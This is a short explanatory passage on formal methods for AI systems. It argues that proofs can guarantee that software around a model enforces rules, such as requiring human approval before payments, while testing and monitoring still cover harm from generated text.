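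For now, the case for formal methods is stronger for the software around the model than for the model itself. A developer can state exactly that an AI agent must not send a payment without a person's approval, and can prove that the program controlling payments enforces this rule whatever text the model produces. If a model writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct, a small checker can confirm the proof without any knowledge of the model. Developers still depend on testing and monitoring to address harm from the text itself, such as wrong medical advice that a reader follows, because these guarantees only cover what the model can do through other software.
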